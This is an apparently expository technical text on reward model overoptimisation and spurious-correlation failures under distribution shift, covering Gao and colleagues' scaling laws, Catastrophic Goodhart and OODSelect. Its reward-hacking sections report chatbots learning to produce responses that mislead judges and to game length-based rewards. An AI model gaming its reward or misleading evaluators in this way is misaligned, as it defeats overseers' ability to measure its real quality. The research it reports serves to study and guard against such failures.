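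## Checking whether optimisation has pushed a proxy past its useful range

A system can cause a distribution shift by optimising a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Suppose people compare pairs of chatbot answers of 50 to 300 words, and usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. A model trained to predict their choices may learn to score longer answers higher. If a developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores from this model, its answers may grow to 2,000 words. Nobody compared answers that long, and the extra words may only waste the reader's time.

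A model that scores responses in this way is called a reward model. It learns from the starting chatbot's responses, but each training update moves the chatbot's responses further from those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this problem as a distribution shift and finds that the standard method may not produce the best chatbot even with unlimited training data. Such a system can go wrong without any outside change, unlike an agent that pursues a learned goal in a new environment.

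### Shrinking gains, a decline and a fall below the start

Harder optimisation can affect true quality in three ways. Each further step may add less true quality than the last. Further steps may lower true quality but still leave the system better than it was at the start. Or they may lower it so far that the system ends up worse than it was at the start.

The proxy has reversed as a whole only if quality falls below the starting model's average. Picking at random among several of that model's responses gives this quality on average, so it is the baseline for chance. If quality has declined from a peak but is still above the baseline, the relationship has reversed only among the responses with the highest proxy scores. Among those, a higher score goes with lower quality, but high-scoring responses as a group are still better than average.

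*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where the proxy correlates with true reward under the starting model's behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves true reward below its starting level. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition. Many experimental papers also apply the term to a decline in true reward from its peak.

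### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. This "gold" model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these choices, optimised a GPT-3 model's responses against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

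They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To measure how far each method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = sum over responses of P × log(P/Q)

where P is a response's probability after optimisation and Q its probability before. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. If the starting model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the optimised model always gives it, KL is log(100), or 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-*n*, KL is log(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.19 for two responses and 3.6 for a hundred.

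With *d* as the square root of KL, they found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)
reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures the early gain and β how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2β*d* for best-of-*n* and α − β − β log *d* for reinforcement learning, which gives these results:

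| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| *d* where the score is back to 0 | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL there, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

For a worked example, let α be 1 for both methods, and let β be 0.25 for best-of-*n* and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values.

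| *d* | KL | Responses needed for best-of-*n* | R, best-of-*n* | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | −1.25 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 64 | far more | −8.00 | −0.32 |

With best-of-*n*, the first unit of distance adds 0.75 to the score and the second adds only 0.25, so gains shrink from the start. The third unit lowers the score but leaves it well above the starting model's, and it falls below that level only after *d* = 4. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at *d* = 2.72 and returns to the starting model's level at *d* = 7.39.

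In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. A penalty on KL during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh judgments *k* times during optimisation. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add together, retraining adds β*d* log(*k*) to the reinforcement learning score, which moves both the peak and the zero crossing *k* times as far out.

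### Where the data end

The evidence for the decline is good. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats) well.

The zero crossing is much less certain. For best-of-*n*, it occurs at four times the KL of the peak, so it falls within the tested 10 nats only if the peak comes before 2.5 nats, or about 32 responses. In the worked example, the score at 60,000 responses would still be about 0.66.

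The fitted curve also can't hold indefinitely. As optimisation increases, it predicts an unlimited loss, which Gao and colleagues attribute to reward models failing on unfamiliar responses. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a bound on how much optimisation can change the average. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of distance *d* can raise the average by at most 1.41 × *d*. By symmetry, it can lower the average by at most the same amount. The best-of-*n* curve in the example breaks this bound beyond *d* = 9.7, where it predicts a lower score than someone could get by deliberately choosing bad responses.

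The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there. They also advise caution in extrapolating, because a more capable model might manipulate its reward model and break the pattern.

The gold score is also a stand-in for quality. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was the right answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the right answer.

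### When large errors are common

The formulas describe a decline but don't explain it. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), examines the reward model's errors. It models the proxy score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* increases, or formally if e^(*tx*) × P(X > *x*) grows without limit for every positive *t*.

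They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an extremely high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. Suppose the probability of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses raises the average proxy score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−*x*) instead, a light tail, each change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

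In the heavy-tailed case, the policy changes almost none of its responses, so average true value stays close to its starting level while the proxy score rises sharply. This result requires V to be light-tailed and KL to approach zero, but not V and X to be independent. If V is heavy-tailed, its average could even go to minus infinity, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post on the same result. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, so reinforcement learning may find others that improve true value.

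Kwa and colleagues also analyse a simpler form of optimisation, which accepts only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, assuming that error and true value V are independent. As the threshold rises, average V returns to its starting level if the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than V's. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, average V grows without limit.

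### Why independent errors cannot cause a reversal

Neither limit is below the starting level, because errors are independent of response quality, so a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. Under this condition, selection can become useless, but it can't favour worse responses on average, however heavy the tail. Average quality can fall below the starting level only if large positive errors are more common among bad responses.

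Light-tailed errors are enough for this, as a numerical example shows. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for 86.4% of responses, and for the rest it has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In one case, the errors affect only bad responses, with quality between −2 and −1. In the other, they affect the same share of responses at random. The last two columns give the average true quality of accepted responses.

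| Proxy score required | Errors only in bad responses | Errors at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| 4 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −1.26 | 1.34 |

At a threshold of 2, the proxy with errors only in bad responses looks slightly better. At 4, nearly all the responses it accepts are bad ones with errors that happened to raise their scores, because truly excellent responses are even rarer. With random errors, average quality dips and then rises again without falling below 0, so a decline from a peak doesn't by itself imply a coming reversal.

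In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal and strong if it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which version holds. They assumed independent errors, so "harmful" here means worse than optimising less, not worse than leaving the system alone.

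*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the largest errors occur when the goal is close to 0. Requiring a proxy score above *m* drives the goal's average toward (η/*m*)^(*b* − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and *b* describes the tail of the error distribution. With η = 1 and *b* = 3, a required score of 10 leaves an average of about 0.01. A lighter tail (a larger *b*) makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy tails caused the reversal.

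Their other example, in which goal and error are jointly normal, cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. At high thresholds, the goal's average is approximately

*m* × (variance of goal + covariance) / (variance of proxy)

where the covariance is between goal and error. The numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy, so its sign is the same at every threshold. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes it positive. A normal proxy that harmed the goal under strong selection would also have harmed it under weak selection, and a developer could have noticed this from the start. The dangerous case is a relation that is positive for ordinary responses and negative for extreme ones.

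Kwa and colleagues think dependence also explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They tested two open reward models on random text, ordinary chatbot output and text found by searching for high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the tail of the whole score rather than of the error. Their search also covered only a tiny part of all possible text. They note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

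### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Later studies have found the same rise and decline in several other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the rise and decline are inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*. It also describes a ranking inversion, in which reward models that reason before scoring do better than others on validation tests but often do worse when developers train chatbots against them.

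Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a conventional reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each response against a list of criteria. During training, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not have caused this, since it would have shifted all of that judge's scores by the same amount. Both results show a decline from a peak, but they don't establish that scores fell below their starting level.

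Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained three chatbots with smaller judges. Every chatbot trained with judges that did not reason before scoring eventually over-optimised. Larger judges delayed the decline and generally raised the peak, as in the 2022 experiments. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. Gold scores kept rising with some judges that did reason, but only because the chatbots had learned to write responses that misled the gold judge too. Both scores can therefore rise while true quality falls.

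Tasks with known answers avoid that problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. Accuracy rose and then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Including the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward went up.

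Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak gain depends on the amount of preference data. They repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40%. Their theory implies that a safe KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The study can't show whether quality falls below that of the starting model, because it uses the best result for each proxy and includes the starting model among the options.

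Among these studies, only *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) clearly shows a model ending up worse than it started. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%. If the model had answered every question, 7.2% would be an almost complete reversal.

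The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, because the reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, and the limit cut off the answer at the end. On the roughly 35 questions it still answered, the model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, its average score fell from 0.10 to about 0.035. Quality fell below its starting level on both measures, but the answers did not reverse. The reward never depended on correctness, so this wasn't a learned proxy whose relation to the goal changed sign.

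For learned reward models and judges, the recent measurements support a decline from a peak but do not establish a fall below the starting level. To distinguish the two, a developer can compare the starting model, the best checkpoint and the latest one on the same new prompts. New prompts matter because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so later checkpoints tend to look worse even if nothing has changed. The developer should also count missing answers separately and have people read some of the highest-scoring responses.

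A developer can look for the peak before training by running best-of-*n* with increasing *n* and scoring the results with a stronger judge. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related similarly in best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score at which best-of-*n* peaks is therefore a more useful guide than the KL at which it peaks, since reinforcement learning reaches the same point at a much higher KL.

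## Looking for reversals that average scores hide

A test score averages over many kinds of examples, so it can stay high while a model fails on some of them. Researchers disagree about how often shortcuts cause such hidden failures under natural shifts (those not designed to produce failures). Most of their evidence comes from comparing many models. If the models that score better in training conditions also score better after the shift, shortcuts seem to do little harm. A ranking inversion occurs when those models score worse after the shift than the others do.

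The following example uses three models that tell cows from camels. Model 1 hardly uses the background and model 3 uses it heavily. The first two columns of figures give each model's percentage accuracy when the background is right and when it is wrong, and the others give its average accuracy in three settings.

| Model | Background right | Background wrong | Training (95% right) | Mild shift (80% right) | Sign change (20% right) |
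|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 76 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 90 | 68 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 72.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 58 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 66.0 |

After the sign change, model 3, the best in training, is the worst of the three. But none of the models has reversed, since even model 3 gets 58% right when the background is wrong. Under the mild shift, the models keep their training order and model 3 leads with 90.0%. That average hides its weaker performance on the fifth of the photographs with the wrong background, where it is 18 points behind model 1.

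A ranking can invert without the cue changing sign. Models 2 and 3 swap places once the background is right in fewer than 10/18 (about 56%) of the photographs, and just below that threshold the background is still right more often than not.

Models can also reverse without changing rank. Suppose one model gets 92% right on usual backgrounds and 10% on swapped ones, and another gets 98% and 20%. If 95% of training images have the usual background, the models score 87.9% and 94.1% in training. If only 10% of images have it after the shift, they score 18.2% and 27.8%. Both models are now wrong more often than right, but the second still scores higher.

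### The case that harmful shortcuts are rare

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on new data from its training conditions and on shifted data, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For most shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line.

They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, and 0.996 for 219 models tested on a similar imitation of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. The fit was weaker for photographs of wildlife from new camera locations, at 0.88 for 66 models already trained on ImageNet and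 0.54 for 63 models trained from scratch.

The lines are straight only on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues offer a theory of why a line appears, based on data in which each answer's examples form a round cloud of points. The shift moves the clouds closer together or spreads them out, and also displaces them in a random direction. For a linear model, the result is approximately

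probit(accuracy after) = *s* × probit(accuracy before)

where *s* is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, divided by the factor by which their spread changes. If *s* is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 60% falls to 57%.

This theory explains the line but leaves out the kind of shift that causes a reversal. The factor *s* is always positive, so a model that starts above chance stays there, apart from a small error term. The random displacement does little harm because, with thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to any model's weights. Swapping the backgrounds of cows and camels, however, changes the data along a direction the model has learned to use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

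They also found exceptions in their data. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue images from several hospitals by whether they contain tumour. Models with about 95% accuracy in training conditions scored from 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs.

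A larger survey, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), trained over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise together, but the relation depended heavily on the dataset.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that where accuracies follow a line, so does the rate at which two networks give the same answer, which researchers can measure without labels. High agreement is still poor evidence of safety, because two networks that both rely on the background will agree even when both are wrong.

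### Why benchmarks and model selection can miss the problem

A benchmark can't reveal the harm from a shortcut if its test data preserve the shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the satellite images as an example. The mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test set doesn't reverse the training correlations. Its images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. The straight line on this benchmark is therefore good evidence about the effect of time, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a regional cue changed sign.

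Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the choice of models can also hide an inverse correlation between performance under training conditions (in-distribution, or ID) and under shifted ones (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They dispute Wenzel and colleagues' statement that no trade-off between the two appeared in the Wenzel survey.

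Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 ordinary models. In nearly all of the ten networks, more passes raised accuracy in training conditions and lowered it on the new hospital.

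The pattern was faint because the ordinary models had similar accuracies under training conditions. To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers, with a penalty that made the layers in each set rely on different features. This produced 24,000 models in total. Across this wider range, accuracy under the shift rose with training-condition accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell, much as true quality did when developers optimised chatbots against a proxy.

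They then showed how a typical study could miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared. What remained was a vertical band of models with similar scores under training conditions but very different scores under shift. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern. A study that keeps only the models with the best training-condition scores will always produce a similar band, so finding no inversion in such a study is weak evidence that none exists.

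Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on four of five further datasets, though its strength varied. It was clear when models assigned research abstracts from later years to 172 subject categories. With yearbook portraits from later years, the two accuracies mostly rose together, and a small trade-off appeared only among the best models. With comments from internet forums, the trade-off was stronger when the researchers retrained the whole language model than when they retrained only its last layer.

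Another of the four, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about natural shifts because it is a synthetic dataset in which the link between birds and backgrounds reverses between training and test. It is usually scored by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so a falling trend means that better models did worse on one group. In the cow and camel example, the "background wrong" column has this kind of falling trend under every shift, and even when there is no shift.

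An inverse pattern can also arise without a reversal, as in Teney and colleagues' theorem. There, a shortcut equals the right answer plus random noise, and the shift changes only the amount of noise, not the shortcut's sign. If the noise grows enough, a model that uses the shortcut will have a larger error than one that doesn't, even though it did better in training. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how common inverse patterns are.

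### When models memorise wrong labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one set of conditions that can produce a ranking inversion: some training labels are wrong, the model fits them all anyway, and the data contain many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the answer. If a photograph of a cow is labelled "camel", for example, the animal's shape can't help the model fit the label, so the model has to use incidental details, such as a fence post in one corner. Larger datasets contain more wrong labels, so the model gives weight to more of these details.

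Each detail may have little effect, but a shift can push many of them in a harmful direction together. Suppose a model gives *k* nuisance features weights of size *w*, and the shift moves each feature by an average of *g* against the sign of its weight, with independent variation of standard deviation σ. For normally distributed shifts, a simplified version of their theorem says that a positive score of *c* changes sign with probability at least

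1 − exp(−*k*(*wg* − *c*/*k*)² / (2σ²*w*²))

provided that the total push, *kwg*, exceeds *c*. With *w* = 0.1, *g* = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, each feature lowers the score by 0.025 on average. Fifty features lower it by 1.25, and the formula guarantees at least a 22% chance of overturning a score of 1. A hundred lower it by 2.5, and the guarantee rises to 99%.

The failure the theorem describes is large, but when the two answers are equally common, it is closer to a badly placed cut-off than to a reversal. The shift lowers every score, whatever the right answer. A cow with a score of 1 ends up at about −1.5, while a camel with a score of −1 ends up at about −3.5 and is still classified correctly. Accuracy falls towards 50% because the model classifies almost everything as a camel, but AUROC changes much less.

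Whether better models do worse under a shift also depends on the shift's direction. Sanyal and colleagues ran simulations in which they trained a model on one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, then built a shift that opposed the sign of each nuisance weight. With wrong labels in the training data, better models did worse under the shift when its angle to the most harmful direction was below 45 degrees. As the angle approached 90 degrees, better models did better again. A random direction among 299 features would typically be within a few degrees of 90, so this theory agrees with Miller and colleagues' theory about random shifts.

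Their image experiments used Colored MNIST, with a shift that was not designed to target the model. They varied the share of wrong labels and trained networks of many widths until the networks fitted every training label. Colour was correlated with the label in 35% of the images in one training setting, 70% in the other and 10% at test. Networks with higher accuracy in training conditions also did better at test at the two lower levels of label noise, but did worse at the two higher levels.

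The researchers repeated the test on about 400 networks, using satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the site was in the region paired with its kind, and each label had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The relation was negative among networks that fitted every label. It was positive when no labels were corrupted, and positive but weaker among networks that stopped training before fitting every label. With corrupted labels but no link between region and site, there was almost no relation.

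In these experiments, the inversion required both the shortcut and memorised errors. The errors may not be necessary in other datasets, since Teney and colleagues found inversions without adding any. A 50% noise rate is far higher than most developers would accept, so the satellite result shows a mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

### Searching the test set for hidden inversions

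In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined existing benchmarks on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy under shift. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

The researchers first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy in training conditions. They then record which examples in the shifted test set each model gets right. For a chosen subset size, an algorithm searches for the examples on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their accuracy in training conditions. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then gradually adjusts the weights, with a penalty that keeps their total near the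 chosen size. The researchers use 60% of the models for this search, another 20% to help choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that the researchers count as inverted, meaning that its Pearson correlation is −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the models follow a straight line, and a few extreme models can change it a lot. Rank correlation uses only the models' order.

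| Test set | Models | Pearson, whole set | Largest inverted subset | Pearson, subset | Rank, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
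| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray subset is known to exceed half of its test set. The comments subset might too, because the researchers tested no subset sizes between 25,000, where the correlation was −0.96, and 50,000, where it was 0.98.

Using rank correlation changes the conclusion for some datasets, although Salaudeen and colleagues say it leaves their conclusions unchanged. For the PACS sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive at the sizes in the table, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative Pearson values. Smaller subsets from hospital 5 do show an inversion on both measures. With 15,000 images, for example, Pearson's correlation is −0.58 and the rank correlation is −0.71.

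The X-ray result is much stronger. The models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the researchers tested them on a fifth, which came from a single institution. On subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 images, both correlations were between −0.91 and −0.99. A hospital that chose among these models by average score would probably pick one that did worse than the others on tens of thousands of those images.

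### Would such a search always find something?

With only two models, such a search almost always succeeds. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 photographs right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 60, only A on 20, and only B on 10. If we remove 11 of the photographs that only A got right, B leads by 70 to 69 on the remaining 89.

B's advantage is confined to 10 photographs. The other 79 are in the subset because including them doesn't quite cancel that advantage. The same applies to OODSelect. The 77% figure for X-rays means that the inversion among some patients outweighs the normal pattern among others until the subset reaches that size, not that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

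Even when the search uses many models, an inversion in those models could still be an accident, so the most important check is whether it also appears in the held-out models. The X-ray data had about 360 held-out models, and their correlations of −0.9 or stronger could not have come from random errors in the models used for the search. The inversion also remained, though weaker, when the researchers searched with some families of network and tested on different ones.

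Random subsets of the same size kept the usual positive relation. For 10,000 X-rays, Pearson's correlation was 0.84 for random images and −0.99 for the selected ones. Subset size therefore doesn't explain the negative correlation, but the objection about searching remains because the random subsets were chosen without a search.

The researchers also measured the correlation on the images that models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was simply finding hard examples. With 10,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.37, far weaker than −0.99. In many smaller subsets it was exactly 0, but this may only mean that every model failed on every image, which leaves no variation in scores to correlate. At hospital 5, difficulty may explain more of the pattern. The 2,500 hardest images there had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the images that OODSelect chose.

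Wrong labels in the test set are harder to rule out. If a clear photograph of a cow is labelled "camel", a better model is more likely to recognise the cow and be marked wrong. Held-out models would show the same pattern, even though no shortcut is involved. The study's results for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and were not trained specifically on these tasks, count somewhat against this explanation. The vision-language models with higher accuracy in training conditions also did better on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00, whereas wrong labels should have made them do worse. But a general preference for one answer could also produce high correlations, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that the public datasets may have been in these models' training data.

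If a shortcut is responsible, the selected examples should share a recognisable feature. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out include centred bobcats in daylight. The X-ray subset differs from the full test set in patients' sex and race, the presence of medical devices, and the category "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart.

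The direction of the pleural difference is more credible than its size. The share of X-rays with "Pleural Other" rises from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset, and the share with no abnormality rises from 38% to 39%. If a pleural condition counts as an abnormality, the subset's two shares can't both refer to all its images, because they add up to 107%. A higher share of pleural conditions in the subset is also only indirect evidence of how models perform on patients who have them. A direct test would score every model on all the patients with pleural conditions, including those OODSelect left out.

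The other evidence of coherence is weaker. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but searching the same records should keep finding the same examples even if wrong labels were the cause. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but they report that this gave inconsistent results. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday photographs.

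OODSelect holds out models but not examples, so it doesn't show whether a new group of patients would produce the same inversion. To find out, a developer could describe the selected group in words, collect new cases that fit the description, and score the same models on them.

Testing the models on the new cases would also show whether any of them has reversed, which a negative correlation can't show. Salaudeen and colleagues report that every model stayed above chance on the selected Camelyon17 images, but some scored near or below chance on the selected Terra Incognita images. Even the scores below chance don't establish a reversal, because the search tends to select examples that good models get wrong, and the mix of species in the subset may lower the score of a model that prefers certain answers.

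By contrast, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports below-chance scores from a known cue. The researchers added an extremely strong artificial shortcut to medical data and flipped it at test time. Models with ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. With weaker shortcuts, special training methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

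OODSelect took 106 to 350 hours of processor time per dataset, mostly because it needs many models. A developer who already suspects a particular cue can skip the search and measure a single model's accuracy on counterexamples.

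## Training a model so that its rule does not reverse

When a model with two possible answers has reversed, inverting its answers raises its accuracy under the shift but lowers it in the training settings. On Colored MNIST, the network that relied on colour scored 17.1% after the correlation between colour and label flipped, so its inverted answers would score 82.9%, more than the 75% a perfect digit reader would get. In the training settings, where the correlation has its original direction, the inverted answers would score only 12.6%.

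Inverting therefore works only if someone knows the cue's sign for every case the model handles. Suppose half of an agency's photographs come from farms where the background indicates the right answer 90% of the time, and half from farms where it does so 10% of the time. A model that follows the background scores 50% overall, and so does its inverse. Someone who knew which farm sent each photograph could invert the answers for the second group and reach 90%, but the accuracy could fall if the relationship between background and animal changed at any of the farms. A model that relies on the animal's shape needs none of this information, so most remedies try to change what the model learns. They differ mainly in the information they require.

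### Labels for the groups in which the cue misleads

If every training photograph is labelled by background as well as animal, the photographs fall into four groups, such as cows on sand. The simplest remedy is to give the small groups more weight. In Li's worked case, where the shape is right in 77.5% of the photographs and the background in 90%, counting each photograph with a misleading background nine times would reduce the background's correlation with the answer to zero. Any weight above about 2.6 would prevent the background rule, because it brings that correlation below the shape's.

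Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Group DRO, in 2019. It measures the loss in each group and gives more weight to groups with high loss, so that training reduces the worst loss instead of the average. If accuracy in the worst group is above 50% on a task with two equally common answers, changing the mixture of groups cannot cause a reversal.

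*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) collects published results for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and a model can use gender as a shortcut. Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%.

Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has labelled, and the labels must separate the counterexamples from the rest. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it on Colored MNIST with whole training settings as the groups, it scored 10.0% after the flip, the same as ordinary training. It did no better because minimising the worst loss across settings amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses, as *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training settings,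 so it also does under any weighting of them.

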